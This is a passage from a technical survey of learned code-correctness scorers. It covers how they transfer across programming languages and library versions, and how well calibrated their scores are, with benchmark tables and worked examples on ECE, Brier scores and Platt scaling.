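All four models did best on Python. JavaScript was hardest for the two stronger models and Java for the other two, which suggests that the gaps are not simply due to one language being harder to read. The files differ between languages, so the size of each gap means little, but that does not explain why the order changes from one model to another. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on about 8,500 programs in the three languages, its average score rose from 46.6 to 71.2, close to the 72.9 of Claude Opus 4.6.

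More is known about how well models write code in less common languages than about how well they judge it. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), current agents solved an average of 72.8% of the Haskell tasks and 50.4% of the Elixir tasks. A model that can write working Haskell has at least some of the knowledge needed to judge it. However, the benchmark used language-model judges only to check the quality of the tasks, so their results do not show how well they would recognise an incorrect Haskell program.

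### The language itself or narrow training data

Most of this evidence suggests that narrow training data is the main problem. Spreading a fixed number of pairs over eight languages raised accuracy in five languages by 12 to 15 points and lowered it by less than one point on Python. If the differences between languages were the obstacle, this should have produced a scorer that was mediocre in all eight. The run on widely used languages came within half a point of the run on all eight, so a scorer may not need examples from every language it will be used on. Go was an exception, since it gained four points when all eight were included.

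Models that write code show a similar pattern. On the same contest problems, Ivanova and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% in Python but only 2.8% in Rust. GPT-OSS-120B solved 71.1% in Python and 70.5% in Rust, so Rust is evidently not too hard for language models in general. Some skills also transfer from Rust to Python. In *SWE-Mirror* (2025), training a small agent only on Rust tasks raised its success on Python tasks from 1.0% to 11.3%.

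The language still matters for errors such as the overflowing midpoint, which a scorer can learn about only from languages where they occur. A benchmark average can hide a scorer's failure to recognize these errors. If 1% of the Java pairs depended on overflow and a scorer got all of them wrong, its accuracy on Java would fall by at most one point. No one has shown, either, that broad training on common languages is enough for rare ones, which the underlying model has read less of.

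For common languages, this lowers the cost of covering several at once. The worst-case estimate for a company with ten languages assumed a full set of training data for each. In the experiment by Paul and colleagues, one set of 50,000 pairs worked almost as well for eight languages as it could have for Python alone. The company would still need some labelled pairs in most of its languages, but the total would not have to grow with the number of languages.

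A team can measure how well a scorer transfers to a language outside the eight before relying on it. About 250 pairs with known answers are enough, by the formula above, to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within five points. The pairs should include mistakes specific to the language, because a scorer trained on other languages is most likely to miss those.

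## Transfer to new libraries, repositories and kinds of code

Even within one language, whether a program works can depend on code outside the scorer's input. Most programs call libraries, and the same call can behave differently between versions of a library.

### The same call in two versions of a library

pandas is a Python library for working with tables of data. Programs used to add rows to a table with its `append` method. The pandas developers removed this method in version 2.0, and their release notes, *What's new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)*, recommend `concat` instead.

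```python
def add_rows(table, new):       # works only before pandas 2.0
    return table.append(new)

def add_rows(table, new):       # works before and after
    return pd.concat([table, new])
```

If a scorer receives the task and the first program but not the pandas version, its input is the same for users of the old and new versions, and so is its score. A score high enough for acceptance gives users of version 2.0 a program that crashes, while a lower score denies users of the old version a working program. A scorer that writes out its reasoning may give different verdicts on different runs, but those differences cannot depend on the pandas version.

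A larger model or more training data would not remove this error. If 30% of projects still use the old version, the scorer does best by always rejecting the program, which is wrong 30% of the time. If the scorer gives a probability instead, its best score is 0.3, which is accurate on average but of little use to any particular project.

Best-of-N selection can avoid the problem here by preferring `concat`, which works in both versions. Sometimes, though, the right order of two candidates depends on the version. Suppose the task is to convert a list of dates to Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970:

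```python
pd.to_datetime(dates).astype("int64") // 10**9
pd.to_datetime(dates).astype("int64") // 10**6
```

pandas 2 converts such dates to a count of nanoseconds, so dividing by a billion gives seconds. pandas 3.0 normally counts in microseconds, as pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* explains, so the right divisor is now a million. For 11:36 on 22 March 2024, the results are:

| Divisor | pandas 2 | pandas 3.0 |
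|---|---|---|
| `10**9` | 1711107360 (correct) | 1711107 |
| `10**6` | 1711107360000 | 1711107360 (correct) |

Neither program stops with an error. A scorer that isn't given the version ranks the same program first in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

The library version also has to be exact. The expression `pd.to_datetime([60], unit="s").astype("int64")` gives 60 billion in pandas 2, 60 in pandas 3.0 and 60 million in pandas 3.1.

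Stating the version would make the inputs different, so the scorer could give them different scores. To give the right scores, it would still need to have learned what changed, and a model trained before 2026 was probably trained on little text about pandas 3.0. Documentation could supply the missing facts. The release notes for pandas 2.0 would help more than the reference manual, because they list the removal of `append` explicitly, while the scorer would have to infer it from a missing entry in the manual. A scorer that reads an agent's whole trajectory might also find the answer there, for example in the error message from a failed call to `append`.

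### Indirect evidence from code generation

No published work appears to measure how a learned scorer's accuracy changes when only the library version changes. The nearest evidence comes from models that write code, and it is indirect because a model that fails to write the right call might still score it correctly.

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) summarises two early results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on VersiCode, which covers 2,207 versions of 300 libraries, than on standard benchmarks. It solved only 39.9% of a separate set of 116 Python problems, each tied to a library version, even with ten attempts per problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which models used outdated calls 25% to 38% of the time.

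*LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models can call the right function, identify it from a description and recall its parameters in different versions of popular Python libraries. Adding the library version to the prompt did not measurably improve any family of models, including frontier ones. If scorers built on such models have the same weakness, adding a version number to their input will not fix it.

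The evidence for documentation is more encouraging. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, in which retrieving documentation for the right version improved code completion. However, *When LLMs Lag Behind* raises the question of whether models follow documentation that contradicts what they learned in training. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) also describes a coding assistant that had internet search but still failed a task where the correct module for a mathematical function depended on the library version.

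Researchers could also adapt a method from *Beyond Repository Boundaries* to test whether a scorer takes the library version into account. The paper's VersionExec benchmark runs generated programs with old and new versions of a library, and discards tasks where the program passes in both. Researchers could keep the programs that pass in exactly one version and show each to the scorer twice, once with each version stated. A scorer that ignores the version would be right exactly half the time, whatever its threshold, so any accuracy above 50% would show that it uses the version.

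### Programs that call libraries

Two studies compare self-contained programs with programs that call libraries in the same programming language. Both use a probe, a very simple scorer that reads the hidden representation of an existing language model without retraining it. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, recorded these representations for pairs of correct and incorrect programs and found the main direction in which they differed. They score a new program by how far its representation lies along that direction.

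They tested the probe on HumanEval, whose 164 Python problems are self-contained, and on BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 Python tasks call libraries such as pandas. On HumanEval, the probe increased the share of problems solved by 21.3% relative to a single answer from the model. The best of the other methods, a trained ranker called RankEF, increased it by 17.7%. On BigCodeBench, the other methods did worse than choosing a candidate at random.

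The probe still worked there, but its 51.1% gain over the single answer overstates how much it helped. Choosing a candidate at random gained 32.5% over that answer, so the sampled candidates must have been better on average. Compared with random choice, the probe gained about 14%.

In a follow-up study, the best way to build such a probe also depended on the benchmark. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compared 576 configurations and found that the best prompt wording, place to read the representation and underlying model all differed between HumanEval and BigCodeBench. A developer who tunes a probe on self-contained problems may therefore choose the wrong settings for code that calls libraries.

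They also trained probes on pairs of programs that differed only in one inserted bug, such as `a - b` in place of `a + b`. On BigCodeBench, these probes distinguished the programs in similar pairs with high accuracy, but this ability did not transfer to ranking the benchmark's ordinary candidates. Both tests used the same libraries, so unfamiliar libraries cannot explain this failure. Comparing HumanEval with BigCodeBench does not isolate the effect of libraries either, because the tasks differ in other ways.

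### Contest problems and GitHub commits

Training data for code with dependencies is scarce because most labels come from tests, and someone has to install the libraries a program calls before testing it. Contest programs usually need only the language itself. People normally install one version of each library, so the label "correct" means that the program is correct with those versions, and the scorer is not given the version numbers.

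Paul and colleagues took 126,586 of Themis-RM's roughly 350,000 code training pairs from commits, which provide labels without running any code. Those commits date from before March 2019, when `append` was still a normal way to add rows in pandas. The commits in their benchmark end in January 2021, so the benchmark cannot reveal errors caused by library changes after that date.

The benchmark does show how scorers trained mainly on contest problems perform on other code. The table gives pairwise accuracy on correctness alone. The first column uses problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews, and the second uses problems from the contest sites AtCoder and Aizu. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

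| Scorer | LeetCode | AtCoder and Aizu | GitHub commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM, 32 billion parameters | 98.3% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Themis-RM, 8 billion | 97.2% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Themis-RM, 0.6 billion | 76.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 97.5% | 85.6% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 97.5% | 84.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron, 70 billion | 97.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% |
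| AceCodeRM, 32 billion | 95.0% | 70.6% | 43.2% |

CodeScaler matches the 8-billion-parameter Themis-RM on LeetCode problems but scores 13 points lower on commits. AceCodeRM does worse than guessing on commits. There are just over 800 commit pairs, so the margin of error is only about three points.

It is less clear that dependencies cause the drop. The same benchmark has 134 pairs that people wrote in the style of GitHub code, and CodeScaler is right on 94.8% of those. Commit pairs are also unusual because their labels come from agreement between language models, so some may be wrong. But random labelling errors cannot explain much of the gap, because they would also limit the largest Themis-RM, which is right on 93.2% of commit pairs.

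The task descriptions may matter more. A contest problem states what the output must be, so the scorer can check the code against it. The descriptions for commit pairs are meant to fit both versions of the code, so the scorer has to identify the better version mainly from the code itself.

Themis-RM was trained on commits collected in the same way as the benchmark's. Even its 0.6-billion-parameter version does at least as well on commits as a general-purpose scorer more than 100 times its size, although it is 21 points worse on LeetCode problems. It may have learned what a typical bug fix looks like, such as an added check for missing values, without being able to work out what the code does. Training on commits clearly helps a scorer judge other commits, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much of that skill would carry over to newly generated code in a real project.

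### From a few repositories to many

Scorers that judge an agent's work are trained on whole projects, so their training tasks do include dependencies. Early scorers used few projects. Shum and colleagues list 11 training repositories for the scorers from SWE-Gym and OpenHands, and 10 for those from R2E-Gym and DeepSWE, another open-source coding agent. SWE-RM used about 170 repositories.

The additional repositories had a modest effect on AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, AUC was 0.752 with the SWE-Gym scorer and 0.768 with SWE-RM. The share of tasks solved with best-of-32 selection rose much more, from 65.4% to 74.6%, but most of that gain probably came from SWE-RM's longer input limit, which alone added 7 points.

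Shum and colleagues also trained scorers on different collections of tasks. SWE-rebench contains real tasks collected automatically from GitHub, and SWE-smith contains tasks made by inserting bugs into working projects. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the second is for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max. The last column shows the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the scores and the observed success rates, so lower is better.

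| Source of training tasks | AUC | Best-of-32 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 / 0.774 | 61.2% / 71.8% | 0.076 / 0.048 |
| SWE-smith | 0.781 / 0.736 | 58.4% / 70.0% | 0.033 / 0.039 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 / 0.742 | 58.8% / 71.4% | 0.087 / 0.044 |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 0.813 / 0.772 | 60.2% / 72.0% | 0.034 / 0.035 |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench | 0.802 / 0.762 | 61.0% / 71.2% | 0.087 / 0.039 |
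| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.807 / 0.765 | 59.6% / 71.4% | 0.138 / 0.107 |
| All three | 0.807 / 0.766 | 61.2% / 71.8% | 0.067 / 0.033 |

SWE-Gym and SWE-smith were the weakest sources when used alone, but together they matched SWE-rebench in AUC. Adding either one to SWE-rebench did not improve AUC. Shum and colleagues chose a mixture of all three partly because it slightly improved calibration. Adding only SWE-smith to SWE-rebench made calibration considerably worse, so more variety does not reliably help.

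All these scores come from SWE-bench Verified, which covers only 12 Python projects and takes almost half its tasks from one of them, the web framework Django. There are no matching scores for new attempts in the training repositories, so the table cannot show how much accuracy a scorer loses on unfamiliar projects. Scorers with little training data tend to select worse as the number of attempts grows, which Shum and colleagues blame on unfamiliar trajectories.

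A scorer trained only on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 had about the same AUC on other models' attempts as scorers trained on those models' own attempts: 0.778 against 0.785 for Flash, and 0.728 against 0.727 for Max. Training on a mix of sources gave the best AUC, 0.804 for Flash and 0.751 for Max, though best-of-32 results differed by at most 1.4 points. On Flash's attempts, mixing also reduced the calibration error to 0.033, compared with 0.113 for training on Claude's attempts alone and 0.148 for training on Flash's own. On Max's attempts, the scorer trained on Max's own work was slightly better calibrated than the mixed one, with an error of 0.067 against 0.082.

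### Showing the judge the codebase

A scorer cannot learn what a function in a private project does from training on more repositories. As with library versions, the same patch may be right in one project and wrong in another, and a scorer given only the patch must score both the same. Letting the scorer read the project addresses this directly.

In the checklist experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, the 4-point loss without repository access eliminated the checklists' advantage over direct scoring by GPT-5 for patches by Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 did not see the repository either. For patches by the stronger Qwen3-Coder, selection with checklists solved 54.2% of tasks with access and 52.8% without, compared with 50.2% for direct scoring, so most of the advantage remained. The standard error of such results is about two points, so the smaller differences could be chance.

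Exploring the repository and writing the checklist cost about 25 cents per issue, and marking each patch cost another 0.3 cents. With 16 patches, the total is less than two cents per patch. While exploring, the agent can also open the file that lists the project's dependencies to find out which version of pandas the patch has to work with.

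## Whether a score can be read as a probability of correctness

Best-of-N selection needs only a good ranking, but a developer deciding whether to use a single patch needs a scorer that is also well calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

A scorer is calibrated if, among all the programs it scores at *p*, the share of correct ones is *p*. To check this, researchers take programs whose correctness they know, usually from tests, and sort them into bins by score. They compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct programs. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated scorer lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high.

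Suppose a scorer has rated 200 programs, half of them correct (invented figures):

| Average score in the bin | Programs | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of programs:

```
ECE = (50 · 0 + 50 · 0.10 + 100 · 0.15) / 200 = 0.10
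```

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a program's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. In this example it is 0.19, assuming every program has its bin's average score. Lower is better, but what counts as low depends on the base rate, the share of correct programs. A scorer that gave every program the base rate *b* would have a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 here. The skill score is the relative improvement on that, (0.25 − 0.19) / 0.25 = 0.24. The German weather service regards a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, according to *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024).

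*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Brier score has two parts. The first is the average squared gap between a score and the fraction of programs with that score that are correct. The second is the variation in correctness that remains among programs with the same score. In the example they are 0.014 and 0.176. Changing the scores to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.75 would reduce the first part to zero but leave the second unchanged, because the 75 correct programs and 25 wrong ones in the top bin would still share a score.

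Sampling noise also raises ECE. If a bin holds 20 programs and each has a 50% chance of being correct, the observed share of correct programs will differ from 50% by about nine percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated scorer appears miscalibrated on a small sample. This had little effect on Shum and colleagues' test of SWE-RM, which spread 16,000 attempts over 10 bins.

### Ranking and calibration are separate abilities

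If half of 200 programs are correct, a scorer that gave all of them 0.5 would have an ECE of 0 but be useless for telling correct programs from wrong ones. Its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. A scorer that gave every correct program 0.4 and every wrong one 0.3 would have a perfect AUC of 1, but its ECE would be 0.45.

Real scorers also show this separation between AUC and ECE, but less strongly. Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM with the scorers from two earlier projects, SWE-Gym and DeepSWE, on attempts by three coding models at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the ECE.

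| Scorer | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.718 / 0.164 | 0.776 / 0.223 | 0.752 / 0.283 |
| DeepSWE | 0.732 / 0.118 | 0.758 / 0.124 | 0.740 / 0.139 |
| SWE-RM | 0.748 / 0.080 | 0.783 / 0.051 | 0.768 / 0.047 |

A scorer's calibration can't be inferred from how well it ranks attempts. On Flash's attempts, SWE-RM separates successes from failures only slightly better than the SWE-Gym scorer does, but its calibration error is less than a quarter as large. The DeepSWE scorer ranks attempts by Flash and Max less well than the SWE-Gym scorer does, but it is much better calibrated. Calibration can't be inferred from best-of-N results either. Two small early versions of SWE-RM improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, although the ECE of one was about three times that of the other.

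SWE-RM's calibration errors of about 0.05 are the best evidence so far that a learned scorer can be well calibrated on real repositories. They probably understate the true error somewhat, because Shum and colleagues also used SWE-bench Verified to choose the training mixture.

ECE can be low even when the scores that users see are inaccurate. The 16,000 attempts include 32 for each of 500 tasks, but with best-of-32 selection, a user sees only the winner for each task. Of the winners, 74.6% were correct for Max and 62.0% for Flash. If the winners' scores averaged 0.95 (an assumed figure), they would be about 20 percentage points too high for Max and 33 for Flash. Because the winners are only 3% of all attempts, this error would add at most about 0.01 to the ECE.

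### Scores learned from pairs

CodeScaler and Themis-RM were trained on pairs of programs for the same task, and their basic loss stays the same if all the scores for a task rise or fall by the same amount. Mapping these scores to the range from 0 to 1 therefore does not make them probabilities of correctness. For example, the sigmoid function turns CodeScaler's average score for correct programs, 10.94, into 0.99998, and its average for incorrect ones, 3.77, into 0.98. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores gives a probability, which is the probability that one program is preferred to the other, and this can be high even if both programs are wrong.

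Fitting a curve from scores to known outcomes would give a more sensible scale, but one curve cannot correct for score shifts that differ between tasks. Suppose wrong programs score 2 and correct ones 6 on one task, while wrong programs score 6 and correct ones 10 on another. If correct and wrong programs are equally common among those scoring 6, the best probability for that score is 0.5, even though the scorer ranks every correct program above every wrong one within each task. Paul and colleagues evaluate scorers on their benchmark by pairwise accuracy, which would be 100% here.

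### When the share of correct programs changes

Scorers trained on separate labels, such as SWE-RM's YES and NO, do not have this problem, but their scores reflect the base rate of correct patches in their training data. A patch that looks doubtful is more likely to be correct if it comes from a model that usually succeeds, so the probability should change when the base rate does.

If correct programs look the same as before, and so do wrong ones, the adjustment is exact. Let *s* be a score that was calibrated at the old base rate, *b*_old, and let *q* be the corrected score at the new rate, *b*_new:

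```
ln(q / (1 - q)) = ln(s / (1 - s))
                  + ln(b_new / (1 - b_new))
                  - ln(b_old / (1 - b_old))
```

Each term is a log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Suppose a team trains a scorer on two correct patches for every wrong one, then uses it on a weaker agent that succeeds 20% of the time. A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The odds of a correct patch were 2 in training and are 0.25 for the new agent, so the corrected odds are 4 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.5, and the probability that the patch is correct is one third. To accept only patches that are at least 80% likely to work, the team would have to raise its threshold from 0.8 to 0.97.

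The ratio experiments with SWE-RM roughly test how much this matters. Shum and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. They evaluated the scorers on attempts by Flash, which succeeds 51.6% of the time, and Max, which succeeds 67.0% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of successful attempts in the training data minus the model's success rate, in percentage points.

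| Training ratio | Share of successes | Gap, Flash | ECE, Flash | Gap, Max | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 66.7% | +15.1 | 0.080 | −0.3 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 50.0% | −1.6 | 0.132 | −17.0 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 33.3% | −18.3 | 0.235 | −33.7 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 20.0% | −31.6 | 0.185 | −47.0 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 11.1% | −40.5 | 0.349 | −55.9 | 0.541 |

Calibration error does not consistently rise with the gap between the training ratio and the model's success rate. The largest gap does coincide with the largest error for both models, and errors are larger in every row for Max, which succeeds more often than Flash. But the scorer trained at 1:1 nearly matches Flash's success rate and is still worse calibrated on Flash's attempts than the scorer trained at 2:1. For Max, the 2:1 ratio matches the success rate almost exactly, yet the ECE is 0.121. Calibration also improves from 1:2 to 1:4, even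 though the gap widens.

A change in the base rate cannot be the only cause of the miscalibration. If it were, the correction would move every score in the same direction, and the ECE could not be larger than the gap, but it is larger in four of the ten cases. It is also larger for the SWE-Gym scorer. Half of that scorer's training attempts were successful, so the gap is less than 2 points for Flash and 17 for Max, but the ECE is 0.223 for Flash and 0.283 for Max.

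The ratio had much less effect on ranking. AUC stayed between 0.778 and 0.805 for Flash and between 0.734 and 0.755 for Max. The best selection result for Max, 71.8% with best-of-32, came from the 1:4 scorer, even though its ECE was 0.299.

The base rate also affects how likely a yes-or-no verdict is to be correct. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a generative verifier with 30 billion parameters to judge coding agents' trajectories. They balanced successes and failures in the reinforcement-learning data, but 66% of the test trajectories were successful. The verifier correctly labelled 85% of the successes and 64% of the failures, so 82% of the trajectories it labelled successful were in fact successful. With the same two rates, that figure would drop to 70% if half the trajectories were successful and to 37% if a fifth were. Hu and Chong report accuracy, precision and recall,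 which do not show how far a user could trust an individual verdict in other settings.

### Too few training examples

A version of SWE-RM trained on only 500 trajectories had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.481, about seven times that of a version trained on 100,000. The cause may be too little training rather than overfitting, in which a model memorizes a few examples and becomes overconfident. Shum and colleagues list a batch size of 128 and a single pass through the data among their training settings. With those settings, 500 examples allow only about four updates, so the scorer would behave much like the untrained model.

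Untrained models can be very lenient. Hu and Chong started from a related version of the same Qwen3 model, which before training labelled only 68 of 43,445 trajectories as failures, although 14,704 had failed. A scorer that gave every attempt by Flash a score near 1 would have an ECE of about 1 − 0.516 = 0.484, almost exactly the reported figure. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the early training teaches the model to label attempts as failures.

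### Errors that cancel between languages

An ECE of 0 does not guarantee that the scores are right for any particular language. Suppose a scorer rates 150 Python programs and 150 Rust programs, and gives each a score of either 0.8 or 0.4 (invented figures):

| Score | Python programs correct | Rust programs correct | All programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
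| 0.4 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

The last column matches the scores exactly, so the overall ECE is 0. But the scores are too low for Python and too high for Rust, and the ECE within each language is 0.13. A team that works only in Rust and accepts programs with a score of 0.8 would find that 40% of them are wrong, twice as many as it expected.

Multicalibration is stricter than overall calibration because it requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, as "Rust programs" and "long programs" do. The idea comes from research on fairness between groups of people. Detommaso and colleagues applied it to language models' answers to factual questions, where a model might be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals.

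The definition allows a small error α. For each group, the average squared gap between score and outcome must be less than α divided by the group's share of the data. This makes the standard weak for rare languages. If α is 0.001, a language that makes up half the data can have a typical gap of up to about 4 percentage points, while one that makes up 1% can have a typical gap of up to about 32.

### What researchers have measured

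Most calibration measurements for code concern a model's confidence in its own programs, usually derived from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Spiess and colleagues did the early work in 2024 with GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now old. They found expected calibration errors (ECE) from 0.09 to 0.73 for this kind of confidence. When GPT-3.5 completed a line of code with an average token probability above 90%, the result passed the tests only 52% of the time.

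They also asked each model whether its own program was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score, much as SWE-RM does with "YES". Without training, the score's calibration was erratic. For GPT-3.5, ECE was 0.04 on a small set of bug fixes and 0.38 on short Python exercises.

Newer models are also poorly calibrated. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) collected 171,420 programs written by three open models and used tests to label each one as correct or incorrect. On recent Python contest problems, Qwen3-Coder's confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.294 before correction.

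Their results also include a breakdown by language for Qwen3-Coder on McEval, which covers 40 languages. They report the average squared gap, and the table gives its square root, a typical gap in percentage points. Platt scaling fits one curve to all the programs. The method in the last column also uses each program's language, length and complexity.

| Language | No correction | Platt scaling | Correction by group |
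|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 75 | 50 | 19 |
| C | 36 | 20 | 14 |
| Lua | 34 | 18 | 18 |
| Python | 25 | 23 | 16 |

For Rust, the model's confidence was almost unrelated to its success, and a single correction for all languages still left a typical gap of 50 points. McEval has only about 43 problems per language, and some of those were used to fit the corrections, so chance probably explains part of the gaps in the last column. But chance cannot explain a difference as large as the one between Rust and Python. When Campos and colleagues grouped programs by only one property, grouping by language helped most and grouping by complexity helped least.

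A much larger study found almost no benefit from calibrating each language separately. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24.8 million code suggestions that a JetBrains model made to programmers in Java, Python and Kotlin. A single Platt correction for all three languages reduced ECE from 0.301 to 0.092. Compared with this shared correction, separate corrections reduced ECE for Python from 0.096 to 0.083, but raised it for Java from 0.082 to 0.100 and slightly for Kotlin.

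The two studies are compatible. In the study by Koohestani and colleagues, programmers accepted 28% of the suggestions in Java, 24% in Python and 23% in Kotlin, so there was little difference between the languages to correct. That study also measured a different outcome, whether a programmer accepted the suggestion, and people accept faulty code and reject correct code that they don't need.

None of these figures comes from a learned scorer. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes calibration as underexplored in software engineering, and there appear to be no published calibration figures for learned scorers by language or library. SWE-RM's figures all come from Python projects, and its training attempts came largely from Python too, so its ECE of 0.05 is not evidence about its calibration on Rust.

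### Correcting scores with labelled programs

Platt scaling is the standard repair. It takes a set of programs with known outcomes and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

```
corrected score = sigmoid(a · x + b)
```

Here *x* is the original score, or its logarithm or log-odds. The base-rate correction is a special case in which *x* is the log-odds, *a* is 1, and *b* follows from the two base rates. If *a* is positive, Platt scaling keeps the programs in the same order, so it cannot improve selection.

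Platt scaling can also reduce ECE without making the scores useful. If a score contains no information about correctness, the best fit sets *a* near 0 and gives every program a score close to the base rate. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". Averaged over all their confidence measures, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but many of the corrected scores were hardly better than the base rate. Similarly, in the JetBrains figures, ECE fell by two thirds, but the skill score only rose from −0.558 to −0.015, which is still slightly worse than giving every suggestion the average acceptance rate.

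Choosing a method by its ECE can therefore mean choosing a worse method. In one comparison by Campos and colleagues, a method that shifts the scores in each bin by a constant had an ECE of 0.014 and a skill score of 0.119. A method that also used groups had a worse ECE, 0.082, but a better skill score, 0.402.

Spiess and colleagues found that Platt scaling could need more than 64 labelled programs before it helped, and that it kept improving as the number of programs rose into the hundreds. A correction fitted on one set of Python exercises worked nearly as well on another, with the skill score falling only from 0.14 to 0.12. A correction fitted on single-line completions failed on whole functions, where the skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. The confidence measure was the product of all the token probabilities, which shrinks as a program gets longer, so a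 curve fitted to single lines is unsuitable for functions.

Platt scaling also did little for program repair. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, attribute this partly to averaging over tokens, most of which are trivial in a repair. If a model writes 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.3, the average is 0.98, although the one doubtful token may be the fix. Across 14 models and three kinds of code revision, the lowest token probability was the best measure of confidence they tried. They also clustered similar samples and fitted a separate Platt curve to each cluster. This reduced calibration error more when models were responding to code reviewers' comments than when they were repairing bugs and security holes.

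Programs can be grouped by cluster or by language, but the method of correction matters as much as the grouping. The simplest method adds a constant to the scores in each group. In the invented example above, it would add 0.13 to every Python score and subtract 0.13 from every Rust score. The average score for each language would then match the share of its programs that are correct, but individual scores would still be off. Python programs with a corrected score of 0.93 would be correct 90% of the time, and those with a corrected score of 0.53 would be correct 60% of the time.

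Iterative methods repeatedly find the combination of group and score range with the largest error and correct it. Campos and colleagues tested two of these methods. The table gives skill scores, where 0 means no better than predicting the base rate and higher is better.

| Method | Contest problems, Qwen3-Coder | Contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B | McEval, Qwen3-Coder | McEval, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
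| No correction | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| Platt scaling | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Constant for each group | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Iterative, narrow score ranges | 0.23 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Iterative, wide score ranges | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The method with narrow ranges was worse than plain Platt scaling in three of the four columns, probably because it had too little data. McEval supplied about 17,000 programs per model, or about 21 for each combination of 40 languages and 20 score ranges, and those 21 come from only a few problems. The version with wide, overlapping ranges avoids this problem and stops when results on separate validation data get worse. But adding a constant for each group did almost as well.

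On contest problems, GPT-OSS failed mostly by returning no runnable code, and a correction that takes code length into account can easily detect such responses. A syntax check would have done much the same, so the large improvement for this model is less impressive than it looks.

More varied training data is a less predictable remedy, since it sometimes made SWE-RM's calibration worse. It also requires retraining, whereas the other methods adjust an existing model's scores.

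The remedies need widely different amounts of labelled data in a new setting. The figures for the base rate and for groups are estimates from the usual margin of error for a percentage near 50%.

| Remedy | Error it can correct | Labelled programs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | A different share of correct programs | About 100 to know the new rate within 10 points, 400 within 5 |
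| Platt scaling | Scores that are too high, too low or too extreme overall | More than 64, and preferably several hundred |
| Constant for each group | Groups that are overrated or underrated on average | About 100 per group for a margin of 10 points |
| Separate corrections at five score levels in each group | Errors that vary with the score as well as the group | About 500 per group |
| More varied training data | Unfamiliar kinds of program | Tens of thousands |

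A scorer is most useful where there are no tests, but without tests a person has to supply these labels. At an assumed 15 minutes per program and $50 an hour, 400 labels cost $5,000. The labelling has to be repeated when the agent or the kind of task changes enough to make the old correction unreliable. Corrections also depend on having enough data. When Koohestani and colleagues fitted them to individual programmers, the average skill score was 0.024 for the most active users and 0.009 for the least active. Corrections for each combination of user and project did harm where data was scarce, with an average skill score of −0.040.

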